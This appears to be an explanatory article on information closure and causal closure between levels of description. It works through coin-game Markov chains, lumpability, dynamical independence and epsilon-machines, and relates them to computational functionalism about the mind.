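# Can a higher-level computational description stand on its own, without the physical details beneath it?

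## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A computer program may contain the line c = a + b. When the program runs, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on which electrons carry those values through the transistors or how the electrons spin. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this line in *Software in the natural world* to show what is peculiar about software, which runs on hardware but follows rules that a programmer can write down without mentioning the hardware. The output is the same each time even though, as the complex-systems scientist Fernando Rosas says in Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges*, the electrons never follow exactly the same paths twice.

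Physical details can be unnecessary outside computers too. Engineers predict how a fluid will flow from its pressure and viscosity, and knowing the positions of individual molecules would not improve the prediction. In living things, only some of the details matter. Heart muscle cells all work in much the same way even though their protein concentrations vary from place to place, but changing one letter of DNA can be catastrophic. The general question is which descriptions of which systems can leave out the physical details without losing anything. It matters especially for brains because one family of theories treats the mind as something like a program.

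In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a circuit that adds two one-digit binary numbers. Both digits feed two gates, devices that each turn two inputs into one output. An EXCLUSIVE-OR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match, which gives the right-hand digit of the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which gives the left-hand digit. If both digits are 1, the circuit outputs 10, which is binary for two.

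A "1" in the machine is some physical state, say a potential of 4 volts, and a "0" is another, say 7 volts. A device that outputs 4 volts only when both its inputs are at 4 volts is then an AND gate. If 4 volts stands for "0" instead, and 7 volts for "1", the same device is an OR gate. Block also describes an AND gate made of switches and an electromagnet, and another made of a cat and three mice. The cat strains hard enough on its leash to lift a door, which lets the third mouse reach the cheese, only when the other two mice come into its view. All three AND gates compute the same function, partly because of their physics and partly because of a rule that pairs physical states with digits.

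### Levels of description

A rule of that kind, called a coarse-graining, connects two levels of description. Two coins on a table give a simple example. The lower level, X, is the most detailed description of the system, in this case the face of each coin, which can be HH, HT, TH or TT with the left coin first. The higher level, Z, ignores some of those differences and gives only the number of heads, which can be 2, 1 or 0. The coarse-graining f, where Z = f(X), sends both HT and TH to 1, so it discards which coin shows the head. Physicists do the same when they group together all the arrangements of gas molecules that produce one temperature and pressure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard case to introduce the idea.

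Philosophers say that a higher level supervenes on a lower one when there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower. The number of heads in a row of coins supervenes on the individual coins, because it cannot change unless at least one coin does. The lower level can still differ without any difference at the higher level, as with HT and TH, which both contain one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the painting's microphysical details. The copy does not have the same author or fetch the same price, because those depend on more than what is on the canvas.

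The strength of "cannot" in this definition depends on the case. With the coins, it follows from arithmetic. With minds and brains, nearly everyone accepts some version of the claim, but philosophers disagree over whether a mental difference without a physical one would merely break the laws of nature or would be impossible in any world.

Since f is many-to-one, several lower-level states can map to the same higher-level state. This is multiple realisability, and the switches and the mice are an example of it. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that the material does not matter, provided the process runs. Chandaria and colleagues rightly warn against inferring the stronger claim from the weaker one, since showing that two materials work does not show that any material would.

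Supervenience holds for every coarse-graining, because fixing X fixes Z whatever f is. It doesn't answer the question about the program line, because that question is about change over time, namely whether the system's current higher-level description is enough to work out its next one.

### Markov chains and bits

Suppose someone plays a game with the two coins. On each turn, if the left coin shows heads, the player tosses both coins; if it shows tails, the player sets both to heads. After HH or HT, each of the four arrangements has probability one quarter. After TH or TT, the next arrangement is always HH. The probabilities for the next turn depend only on the present arrangement, so knowing the earlier turns would not improve the prediction. A process with this property is a Markov chain. In *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018) assume that the lower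 level always behaves this way, for the usual reason that a complete description of a system's state should make its history irrelevant to predicting what comes next.

Information theory puts a number on how uncertain a forecast is. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has looked at it. Its formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p(x) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can guess it fairly well, and a two-headed coin has none. Two fair coins, tossed together, have 2 bits. The number of heads they show has only 1.5, because it has three possible values and one of them (a single head) comes up half the time.

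Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Toss two fair coins under a cloth and let a friend who can see them announce only the number of heads. Half the time the announcement is 2 or 0, and it settles the arrangement completely. The other half it is 1, and a full bit of doubt remains between HT and TH. The average remaining doubt is half a bit, so the count carries 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits about the arrangement.

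Conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y|Z), measures how much information Y adds about X when Z is already known. If you already know the count, looking at the left coin gives you one more bit when the count is 1 and nothing otherwise, which averages to half a bit.

The same ideas apply to forecasts. When the count in the game is one, the next count depends on which coin shows the head. If it is the left coin, the player tosses both, and the next count has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it is the right coin, the next count will be 2, so its entropy is zero. Someone who sees only the counts cannot tell which case holds, even from earlier counts, because in this game a count of one comes up only after a toss, and a toss produces HT and TH equally often. The lower level therefore adds information about the next count. A higher level has information closure when the lower level adds zero bits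 about the higher level's next state beyond what the higher level's own past provides.

### Two meanings of causal closure

"Causal closure" has two senses, and a reader who confuses them will think that some perfectly consistent positions contradict themselves.

The older sense of closure concerns physics as a whole. Papineau (2005), *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, states the thesis that every physical effect with a sufficient immediate cause has a sufficient immediate physical cause. The condition allows for quantum events that have no sufficient cause. Papineau argues that physical causes still fix the probabilities of these events, so anything non-physical that changed those probabilities would violate the thesis. Other subjects, such as biology and psychology, are not closed in this sense, since a meteorite helped kill off the dinosaurs and sitting on a thumbtack causes pain.

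The newer sense concerns one level of description of one system. Rosas and colleagues call a higher level causally closed when setting some of its variables guarantees particular outcomes in others, however the lower level produces those settings. Lower-level differences then affect the higher level's future only if they change something at the higher level. In the program, fixing a and b guarantees c, whichever electrons are involved.

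Closure of physics excludes causes from outside physics, while closure of a level excludes influence from the finer detail beneath it. Both can hold at once, as a change to the rules of the coin game shows. If the player turns both coins over on every turn, a count of 2 becomes 0, a count of 0 becomes 2, and a count of 1 stays at 1, whichever coin has the head. Starting from HT, we can turn the coins to get TH and then count, or we can count first and then apply the rule for counts. Both routes give 1. Atay and colleagues test whether a higher-level description is closed by checking that the two routes agree for every starting state. The count passes this test, and every coin movement still has ordinary physical causes in fingers, muscles and nerves.

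In the tossing game, physics is still closed, but the count of heads is not. A player who arranges for one head on this turn can be sure of two heads on the next only if that head is on the right coin. The closure of physics therefore doesn't settle whether a given higher level is closed, so each level has to be examined separately.

Calling a level closed means only that, while the system runs undisturbed, its finer details make no difference. Outside events can still disrupt it. If someone pulls the plug while the program is running, for example, c gets no value. Philosophers separately dispute whether a closed level is also a cause in its own right when the physical causes beneath it already suffice, which is known as the problem of causal exclusion.

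### Why theories of mind care

Cognitive scientists often say that the mind is the software of the brain. If the slogan is right, the mind relates to neurons roughly as the program statement c = a + b relates to the electrons in a computer running it. As far as the theory goes, Block writes, it does not matter whether our gates consist of "gray matter, switches, or cats and mice", though he thinks that finding the program would still take physiology. The usual vocabulary comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of analysis in 1982. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, such as putting a list of names in order. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, since bubble sort and merge sort reach the same ordered list by different routes. The implementational level describes what physically carries out the steps,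 which might be a laptop or a person with index cards. Chandaria and colleagues treat these levels as successive coarse-grainings of one system. The algorithmic level groups together all the implementations that run the same algorithm, and the computational level groups together all the algorithms that compute the same function.

Computational functionalism is the thesis that having the right computational organisation is sufficient for having a mind, consciousness included. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls this computational sufficiency. Butlin and colleagues (2023), as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, take computations of the right kind to be necessary as well as sufficient for consciousness. Functionalism in general is broader, since it defines a mental state by its causal role and leaves open whether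 that role is computational. Pain's role, for example, might include its effects on hormones. Most philosophers who hold the computational view place it at Marr's algorithmic level, not the level he called computational. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, find a version at Marr's computational level in Alan Turing, whose test for intelligence looks only at inputs and outputs. On Chalmers's account, a brain has a computational organisation only if its physical states can be grouped into types that match the states of the computation one to one. Whenever the formal rule leads from S to S′, any physical state of type S must reliably cause one of type S′. This grouping is a coarse-graining, and because the condition applies to any state of type S, it requires closure, meaning that finer differences among those states must not change which type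 comes next. Some critics of computational functionalism argue that brains have no higher level that meets this requirement.

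## When a higher level predicts itself

Settling that disagreement takes a condition that one can check for any system and any coarse-graining. Information closure is such a condition. In symbols it reads

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0,

where X is the lower level, Z = f(X) is the higher level, and each past includes the present moment. Read aloud: once you know the higher level's own past, learning the lower level's past does not improve your forecast of the higher level's future. The future here may be the next step or any number of steps, and the condition has to hold for all of them. When the left-hand side is greater than zero, its value is the information leak, in bits.

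We can picture two forecasters, a lower-level one with the complete record of X and a higher-level one with only the record of Z. Since Z follows from X, the lower-level forecaster can reconstruct everything the other sees, so she can never do worse. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, writes the leak as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their forecasts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so if a level is closed, both forecasters give the same probabilities after every history that can occur.

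In the coin game where the player tosses both coins after a left head and otherwise sets both to heads, the count of heads is 2 on half of the turns in the long run, 1 on a third and 0 on a sixth. The lower-level forecaster has an advantage only when the count is 1, where seeing which coin shows the head adds about 0.55 bits of information about the next count. Averaged over all turns, the leak is 0.18 bits. In the game where the player turns both coins over, the leak is zero.

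### From lumped chains to dynamical independence

The idea began in the textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, where John Kemeny and Laurie Snell asked when a Markov chain is still a Markov chain after some of its states are merged. According to Geiger and Temmel's *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012), Kemeny and Snell coined the word "lumpability" for this property. The question has practical value because a smaller chain is easier to simulate. Their theorem, which Atay and colleagues restate, is that a chain is lumpable if, for every pair of groups of merged states, all the states in one group have the same total probability of moving into the other. Those shared totals are then the transition probabilities of the merged chain. So one can check lumpability by adding up entries in the table of transition probabilities, without calculating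 any entropies.

Information theory entered this subject through biology. In *Information and closure in systems theory*, Bertschinger and colleagues (2006) wanted to measure how autonomous an organism is from its surroundings. As *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (2023) explains it, their condition is that the environment's current state adds no information about the system's next state once the system's own current state is known. A sealed box can meet this condition trivially, because nothing gets in. A plant whose internal clock keeps perfect step with the seasons meets it nontrivially, because the clock already tracks the season and the weather adds no information about the plant's next state.

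*The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives a measure that separates these cases. It is the information the environment gives about the system's next state, minus the part that the system's own state does not already contain. The plant scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits, and the sealed box scores zero. According to Biehl and Kanai's *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020), Bertschinger and colleagues thought this non-trivial kind of closure might capture what it means for a system to model its environment, whatever its internal structure.

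The same test applies to levels of description if the lower level takes the environment's place. It then checks whether the physical details improve a prediction of the higher level's future made from the higher level alone. Pfante and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison between different methods of level identification*, used this version and compared it with other tests of a level, such as whether coarse-graining and then moving forward in time gives the same result as moving forward and then coarse-graining. Their condition uses only the present values of X and Z, and Rosas and colleagues point out that this makes it equivalent to Kemeny and Snell's property.

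Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, gave the general version, which uses full histories. They call a higher level dynamically independent when, given its own history, it is statistically independent of the lower level's history. They measure departures from this condition with dynamical dependence, a form of transfer entropy, which is already common in time series analysis. Re-encoding or rescaling the variables doesn't change its value. If one level is dynamically independent of the level below it, and a still coarser level is dynamically independent of that one, then the coarsest level is also dynamically independent of the lowest.

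Barnett and Seth use a galaxy as an example. Its total momentum never changes, and the average position of its stars moves in a straight line at constant speed, so one can forecast both perfectly without knowing where any single star is. They add that an arbitrary way of summarizing the galaxy in a few numbers would almost certainly not allow such forecasts.

Closure does not guarantee that a level is interesting. Merging all the states into one gives a closed level, because there is nothing left to predict. A component of pure random noise is closed too, since neither forecaster can predict it at all. Barnett and Seth accept that a dynamically independent level need not predict itself well. Rosas and colleagues take this as a reason to also examine a level's causal states (classes of past histories that give the same forecast).

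### Three states

The smallest useful example has three states, a, b and c. The coarse-graining merges a and b into 0 and turns c into 1. Suppose that from a the chain stays at a with probability 0.7 and goes to c with probability 0.3, and that from b it stays at b with probability 0.7 and goes to c with probability 0.3. At the lower level it matters a great deal whether the chain is at a or b, since it will probably still be there on the next step. The higher level records only whether the chain is at c, and the chance of that is 0.3 either way. Rosas and colleagues derive the general condition, which is

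p(c|a) = p(c|b).

If we raise p(c|b) to 0.6, a forecaster who sees only 0 no longer knows whether the chance of a 1 is 0.3 or 0.6, but one who can tell a from b does.

This condition assumes that the higher-level forecaster uses only the present value. In a chain that cycles from a to b to c and back to a, p(c|a) is 0 and p(c|b) is 1, so the chain is not lumpable. But the higher-level record reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and anyone who knows the present and previous values can predict the next. The level is therefore closed under the full definition, which allows the use of the past. Rosas and colleagues make the same point with a cycle of four states.

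Exact closure is also fragile. A three-state chain has six probabilities that can be chosen freely, and the condition requires two of them to be exactly equal. Geiger and Temmel cite a general theorem by Gurvits and Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains, which means roughly that a slight change to the probabilities will normally destroy the property.

Rosas attributes closed levels to symmetry. Suppose that some operation, such as swapping the left coin with the right, leaves the rules of the process unchanged. If we merge all the states that the operation turns into one another, the resulting level is closed. Swapping the coins turns HT into TH and leaves HH and TT unchanged, so the merged states are the counts of heads. The game in which the player turns both coins over has this symmetry, and its count is closed. The tossing game lacks it because the left coin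 has a special role, and its count is not closed. In Rosas's simulations of a small artificial neural network, levels derived from symmetries predicted their own future substantially better than random coarse-grainings of the same size.

### A coin toss decided one step early

Rosas and colleagues adapt a second example from Pfante and colleagues, in which the higher level looks perfectly self-contained and is not. The chain has four states. States 1 and 2 count as A at the higher level, and states 3 and 4 count as B. Each row gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others:

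| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (A) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (B) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

From states 1 and 3 the chain always moves into A, and from states 2 and 4 it always moves into B. (One equation in the paper names 1 and 4 as the states that lead to A. This is a misprint, and the leak is the same either way.)

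You could build this process with coins and a cup. Someone always tosses a coin one turn ahead and keeps the result under the cup until its turn. The higher level is the side now showing, A or B. The lower-level state also includes the side under the cup. In state 1, A is showing and A is under the cup. In state 2, A is showing and B is under the cup, and so on.

A forecaster who sees only the sides on show sees a sequence that looks like tosses of a fair coin. Past values don't help her predict the next one, so her uncertainty is always 1 bit. A forecaster who can look under the cup has no uncertainty. The leak is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that a level with two values can leak. No statistical test on the higher-level record could reveal this leak, because the record has the same statistics as a fair coin's. To find out whether a level is closed, an experimenter has to measure the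 lower level too.

The covered-coin chain fails Kemeny and Snell's condition, because states 1 and 2 belong to the same group but lead to A with probabilities 1 and 0. The merged process is still a Markov chain if all four states are equally likely at the start, because it is then a sequence of fair tosses. Mathematicians call a chain weakly lumpable if the merged process is Markov for at least one starting distribution, and strongly lumpable if it is Markov, with the same transition probabilities, for every starting distribution. The covered-coin chain is only weakly lumpable, because if it starts in state 1, the next value is A with probability 1 instead of 1/2.

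There is a neat way of seeing the difference in entropies. For a Markov chain X in its long-run state,

H(next Z | present Z) ≥ H(next Z | past of Z) ≥ H(next Z | present X).

Weak lumpability means that the first two quantities are equal, and strong lumpability means that all three are. For the covered coin, they are 1, 1 and 0. Atay and colleagues, who define closure using present values, as Pfante and colleagues do, prove that a closed level is always a Markov chain. The converse is false, because the covered coin is a Markov chain but isn't closed.

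The distinction matters when someone interferes with a system. Strong lumpability depends on the transition probabilities, which stay the same whatever state the system starts in. Weak lumpability also requires the lower-level states to occur in the right proportions, which a disturbance can upset. Rosas and colleagues conclude that information closure is the more robust property.

### Nearly closed levels

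Systems outside mathematics are unlikely to satisfy an exact equation between probabilities, so we also need to know what happens when closure nearly holds. Suppose the side under the cup influences the next side on show without determining it. States 1 and 3 now lead to A with probability (1 + d)/2, and states 2 and 4 lead to A with probability (1 − d)/2, where d runs from 0 to 1. When the chain reaches A or B, it is equally likely to land in either of the two states there. The higher-level record is still a sequence of fair coin flips for every value of d. The leak is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + d)/2.

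| d | Chance that states 1 and 3 lead to A | Leak, in bits per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The leak shrinks faster than the influence that causes it. Halving a small d cuts the leak to about a quarter. At d = 0.2, looking at the lower level would remove only 3% of the higher-level forecaster's 1 bit of uncertainty, so for most purposes we would call the higher level closed.

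Whether a level is closed enough depends on what we want to use it for, because even small leaks can matter to someone who exploits them on every step. At d = 0.2, a gambler who could see the lower-level state and bet a fifth of his money at even odds on the likelier side each time would, in the long run, double his money about every 34 bets.

The leak is an average, so rare failures barely affect it. A lower-level state that comes up once in a million steps will hardly change the leak, even if it makes the higher level's prediction completely wrong. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a worst-case measure called the closure defect. The defect is the largest distance, over a chosen set of starting states, between the result of coarse-graining before the step and the result of coarse-graining after it. If the defect stays below a tolerance fixed in advance,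 the level is approximately closed at that tolerance. Atay and colleagues propose a measure of the same type.

For the softened coin, the best higher-level rule gives A a probability of 0.5, while the lower-level states give it (1 + d)/2 or (1 − d)/2. The defect, measured as the gap in probability, is d/2, or 0.1 when d is 0.2. But if the set contains only starting distributions in which states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and so are states 3 and 4, the defect is zero for every d. This is weak lumpability again, so a claim of approximate closure is incomplete without the conditions it covers.

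Epidemics show why researchers accept approximate higher-level descriptions. A population of 100 people, each either infected or susceptible, has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, but the number infected has only 101 possible values. If everyone meets everyone else equally often, any two people are interchangeable, and the number infected is closed. In a real network of contacts, it matters who is infected, because someone with fifty contacts passes on more infections than someone with two. Exact symmetries in the network would still allow some people to be merged, but large random networks usually have very few. KhudaBukhsh, Auddy and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries*, merge people whose surroundings in the network look alike out to a given number of links. The merged process is only approximately Markov. They measure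 the error with a Kullback–Leibler divergence per unit of time and prove that it falls as they compare the surroundings further out.

### Memory and noise

When a level is not closed, something has to make up the difference between what the higher level's rule predicts and what happens. Part of it is memory. Atay and colleagues derive an identity that divides the gap exactly:

I(next Z; X | Z) = I(next Z; earlier Z | Z) + I(next Z; X | past of Z).

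The left side is the lower-level forecaster's advantage over someone who knows only the higher level's present value. The first term on the right is the part of this advantage that the higher-level forecaster can recover by remembering earlier values. The second term is the leak, the part that remembering cannot recover, so it looks like random noise at the higher level.

Memory recovers all of the gap in the three-state cycle and none of it in the covered-coin chain. A third chain, from Geiger and Temmel, has four states merged in pairs. Its probability of moving into A is 1 from state 1, one half from state 2, and a quarter from states 3 and 4. Remembering one earlier value helps the higher-level forecaster slightly, and remembering more gives no further help.

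| Chain | Gap, in bits | Recovered by memory | Leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-state cycle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Covered coin (d = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Geiger and Temmel's chain | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.18 |

Physicists reached the same division in the 1960s by a different route. Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori found a way to rewrite the exact equations of a large system so that only a few chosen variables appear in them. A heated room gives a small version of their method. Suppose we track the temperature of the air every hour and ignore the walls, and suppose the true rules are

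next air = 0.7 × air + 0.3 × wall,

next wall = 0.1 × air + 0.9 × wall.

To get rid of the wall, we substitute its rule into the rule for the air, then substitute again for the wall an hour earlier, and continue back to the start. The result is

air(t+1) = 0.7 air(t) + 0.03 [air(t−1) + 0.9 air(t−2) + 0.81 air(t−3) + …] + 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ × wall(0).

This equation is exact. The first term is an ordinary higher-level rule. The bracketed term represents memory. Earlier air temperatures matter because they warmed the walls, which now warm the air. The last term depends on the walls' initial temperature, which an observer of the air does not know. In this room she can soon work it out, because two readings of the air temperature are enough to calculate the wall temperature. A liquid has far too many molecules for an observer to work out their initial states this way, so physicists usually treat the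 last term of the Mori–Zwanzig equation as random noise.

The example also suggests that we can safely leave out details that settle quickly. The memory in the bracket fades by a tenth each hour because the walls keep 0.9 of their own temperature each hour. If they kept only 0.1, the memory would fade by nine tenths each hour, and a rule based on the last two or three air temperatures would work very well.

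Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, developed a theory of nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Their example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the offices in each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. One can therefore study each room over short periods while ignoring the others, and over long periods track a single temperature per room instead of one per office.

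A mote of dust drifting between two rooms shows how little the lower-level details can add to a prediction. Suppose that each minute the mote is equally likely to be in the half of its room near the door or in the far half, wherever it was before. It leaves the room with probability 3% from the near half and 1% from the far half. Exact closure requires these probabilities to be equal, and they differ by a factor of three. But knowing which half the mote is in reduces the uncertainty about next minute's room only from 0.141 to 0.138 bits, because leaving is rare from either half and the mote's position is soon out of date. If the mote instead stayed in the same half for hours, its past rooms would also help predict the next one, because a mote that had stayed in a room a long time would probably be in the far half and so less likely to leave.

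Averaging can also help a higher level predict itself. Coarse-graining can make a deterministic system look random, as Atay and colleagues note, but it can also remove randomness that exists at the lower level. Jost (2018), in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis*, gives the example of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell produces its electrical pulse, or spike. These equations are deterministic and accurate at the scale of the cell. At the scale of molecules, the quantities in them become probabilities that ion channels, which are pores in the cell's membrane, will open or close. If 10,000 channels each open independently half of the time, the open fraction typically differs from one half by about half a percentage point. With only 100 channels, it differs by about five. The same equations can therefore be nearly closed for a large patch of membrane but much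 less so for a small one.

Jost observes more broadly that simple, self-contained laws hold at particular scales and tend to fail above and below them. Newton's laws describe planetary orbits very accurately, but they do not explain a planet's geology, and physicists turn to statistics when very many bodies attract one another. Jost considers it an open question why such scales exist and why they seem to be rare.

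### Algorithms with inputs

One objection is that closure cannot be a test for algorithms at all, because algorithms take inputs from outside. A sorting program does not determine which list its user will enter next, and a person's train of thought changes when someone calls their name. On this view, if algorithms had to be closed, almost nothing would count as an algorithm, not even a computer program.

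This is correct about closure in the original sense of Bertschinger and colleagues, which is between a system and its environment. A program that responds to its user is open in that sense, as it should be. Closure between levels means that the physical details under the program don't improve the forecast, and a system can be closed in this sense while still being open to its surroundings.

Inputs complicate the measurement, though. Suppose a lamp has a button that toggles it, and someone presses the button at random in half of all minutes. Knowing whether the lamp is on doesn't help predict whether it will be on a minute from now, and neither does knowing whether someone will press the button, but knowing both is enough to predict it exactly. *The Information Theory of Individuality* gives this pattern, the exclusive-or, as the standard case in which system and environment predict the system's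 next state only jointly.

The size of the leak depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the lower level covers only the lamp's wiring, neither forecaster has information about the next press, and the leak is zero. If it covers the whole room, the lower-level forecaster can see a finger moving toward the button, and the leak is 1 bit, even though the lamp is the same.

The remedy is to give both forecasters the inputs. Barnett and Seth define dynamical independence in this form, relative to an environment:

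I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z, inputs) = 0.

Forecasts several steps ahead need the inputs that arrive in the meantime. Given the lamp's present state and the button presses, the higher-level forecaster is never wrong, so knowing about the finger that presses the button doesn't improve its forecasts. A sorting program also passes the test once both forecasters have the list. The test therefore still applies, but the objection shows that both forecasters must be given the inputs. A sorting program still fails this version if a warm transistor can change the order of its output.

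Random noise is harder to classify. Many algorithms use random numbers on purpose, and a computer may take them from electrical noise in its own chip. This noise is a physical detail of the machine, but it is also an input to the algorithm. The program is closed if we count the noise as an input and leaks if we don't. But if we could count anything as an input, the test would be empty, because we could make any leaky level closed by relabelling whatever leaks. In the covered-coin chain, for example, we could call the side under the cup an input. The 1-bit leak would vanish, but the only rule left would be "show the input".

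One reasonable test is to imagine replacing the detail with fresh random numbers that have the same probabilities. If the higher level would behave the same way statistically, the detail only supplies randomness, which could come from any other source with those probabilities. The covered coin passes this test. If we tossed it again just before showing it, the record would still be that of a fair coin, although this particular run would come out differently. We need to look under the cup to predict the exact sequence, but not to build another process of the same kind.

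Replacing hidden details with random numbers can fail when several parts of a system depend on the same detail. Suppose two displays show the same hidden coin, so they always agree. If each display got its own random numbers, they would disagree half the time. To reproduce their behaviour, the higher-level description must include a single random source for both.

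## When a higher level carries out a computation of its own

If a level is closed, its own past is enough to predict its future as well as possible. But a closed level isn't necessarily a program, since a record of fair coin tosses is closed and nothing in it resembles a calculation. Rosas and colleagues use computational mechanics to find out what, if anything, a level computes. This field grew out of methods for detecting chaos in turbulent fluids, as the physicist James Crutchfield recounts in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017). It mainly works by grouping together histories that predict the same future.

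### Sorting histories by their futures

If a sequence repeats A, A, B, B forever and we have seen only the last two symbols, they can be AA, AB, BB or BA. We first sort these histories by the next symbol. B follows both AA and AB, and A follows both BB and BA, which gives two groups. Then we sort by the next two symbols. BB follows AA but BA follows AB, so that group splits, and the other splits in the same way. Sorting by more symbols splits nothing further, and the four remaining groups are the causal states of the sequence. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* presents this construction as a series of finer and finer groupings that ends when all the histories in each group give the same predictions for futures of every length.

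The method also works for random sequences. Suppose a source never produces two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A typical stretch is 1101011101. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last one, so this source, known as the Golden Mean process, has two causal states, one for histories ending in 0 and one for histories ending in 1.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, also describe a source whose 1s come only in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. After 01 the next symbol must be 1, but after 011 it can be either. To predict what follows a run of 1s, we have to count back to the last 0, however far away it is, so no Markov chain with a limited memory reproduces this source. It still has only two causal states, because the prediction depends only on whether the number of 1s since the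 last 0 is even or odd.

The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the symbol that goes with each move. The entropy of its states measures how much information about the past the machine must store.

| Source | Causal states | Memory, in bits | Uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased coin (2/3 heads) | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
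| A, A, B, B repeated | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| No two 0s in a row | 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1s in even blocks | 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

No smaller machine predicts as well, because merging two causal states would pool histories that have different forecasts. Splitting a causal state would make the machine store a distinction that never improves its predictions.

The current state and the next symbol also determine the next state. Suppose two histories in the same causal state are followed by the same symbol. Before that symbol, every possible continuation had the same probability given either history, including those that begin with the symbol. Every continuation after the symbol therefore also has the same probability given either history, so the two are again in the same causal state.

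### A hidden cause and an automaton

Because of this last property, we can read an epsilon-machine in two ways. The first is as a hidden cause that produces the data. For the source with even blocks, we can picture someone behind a screen, so that we see only what she writes. She starts in the "even" state, where she tosses a fair coin. On tails she writes 0 and stays in "even". On heads she writes 1 and moves to "odd", where she always writes 1 and moves back.

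In the other reading, the symbols are inputs and the machine is an automaton, the kind of device that runs vending machines, lifts and traffic lights. Each 1 switches it between "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves it in "even". If a 0 arrives in the "odd" state, the machine has no move, which means the sequence has broken the rule. Read this way, the machine computes whether the number of 1s so far is even.

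Most models with hidden states don't allow the second reading, because the same state and symbol can lead to different next states, so someone reading the symbols would lose track of the current state. Rosas and colleagues use the double reading of epsilon-machines to connect causation and computation.

Rosas and colleagues note that causal states predict the effects of interventions only if we observe the whole system. When part of the system is hidden, causal states are still the best available predictors, but they may not be causes. In the covered-coin chain, for example, the visible sides look like fair tosses, so their epsilon-machine has a single state, even though the coin under the cup determines every outcome.

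### The same future, predicted from below

For any higher level Z = f(X), we can build an epsilon-machine from Z's own record. Rosas and colleagues add a second machine, the upsilon-machine (for "underlying"), which groups the histories of the lower level X only by what they predict about Z. It therefore keeps exactly the lower-level distinctions that matter for predicting Z's future.

In the three-state chain from the previous section, states a and b count as 0 and state c counts as 1, and the chance of moving to c is the same from a as from b. The upsilon-machine merges a and b because the forecast of the 0s and 1s is the same from either state. The higher level's own epsilon-machine makes the same distinctions, so the two machines match. They differ in the covered-coin chain, where the upsilon-machine has two states, one for each side that can be under the cup, and the epsilon-machine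 of the visible sides has one.

Rosas and colleagues define a level as causally closed when its two machines are equivalent, meaning that their states pair off one to one. Every difference in the lower level that matters to the higher level's future then shows up at the higher level.

Matching machines sound like a stricter demand than a leak of zero bits, which compares only the quality of two forecasts. The first theorem of Rosas and colleagues shows that the two conditions are equivalent. Write U for the state of the upsilon-machine and E′ for the state of the higher level's epsilon-machine. The leak is then

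I(U; future of Z) − I(E′; future of Z).

If the machines match, the difference is zero. Conversely, if the difference is zero, E′ predicts the higher level as well as the full lower-level history does. U is the coarsest summary of lower-level histories that predicts this well, so U is a coarse-graining of E′. But E′ is the coarsest fully predictive summary of the higher level's record, so merging any of its states would lose information. U and E′ therefore match one to one.

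The proof works because merging histories with different forecasts always increases uncertainty about the future. In the covered-coin chain, merging a history that makes A certain with one that makes B certain gives an even chance of each, which raises the uncertainty from zero to one bit.

### Two routes to one machine

So far we have compared two machines that both predict the higher level. The lower level also has its own epsilon-machine, which predicts everything about X, and we can ask how the higher level's machine relates to that one.

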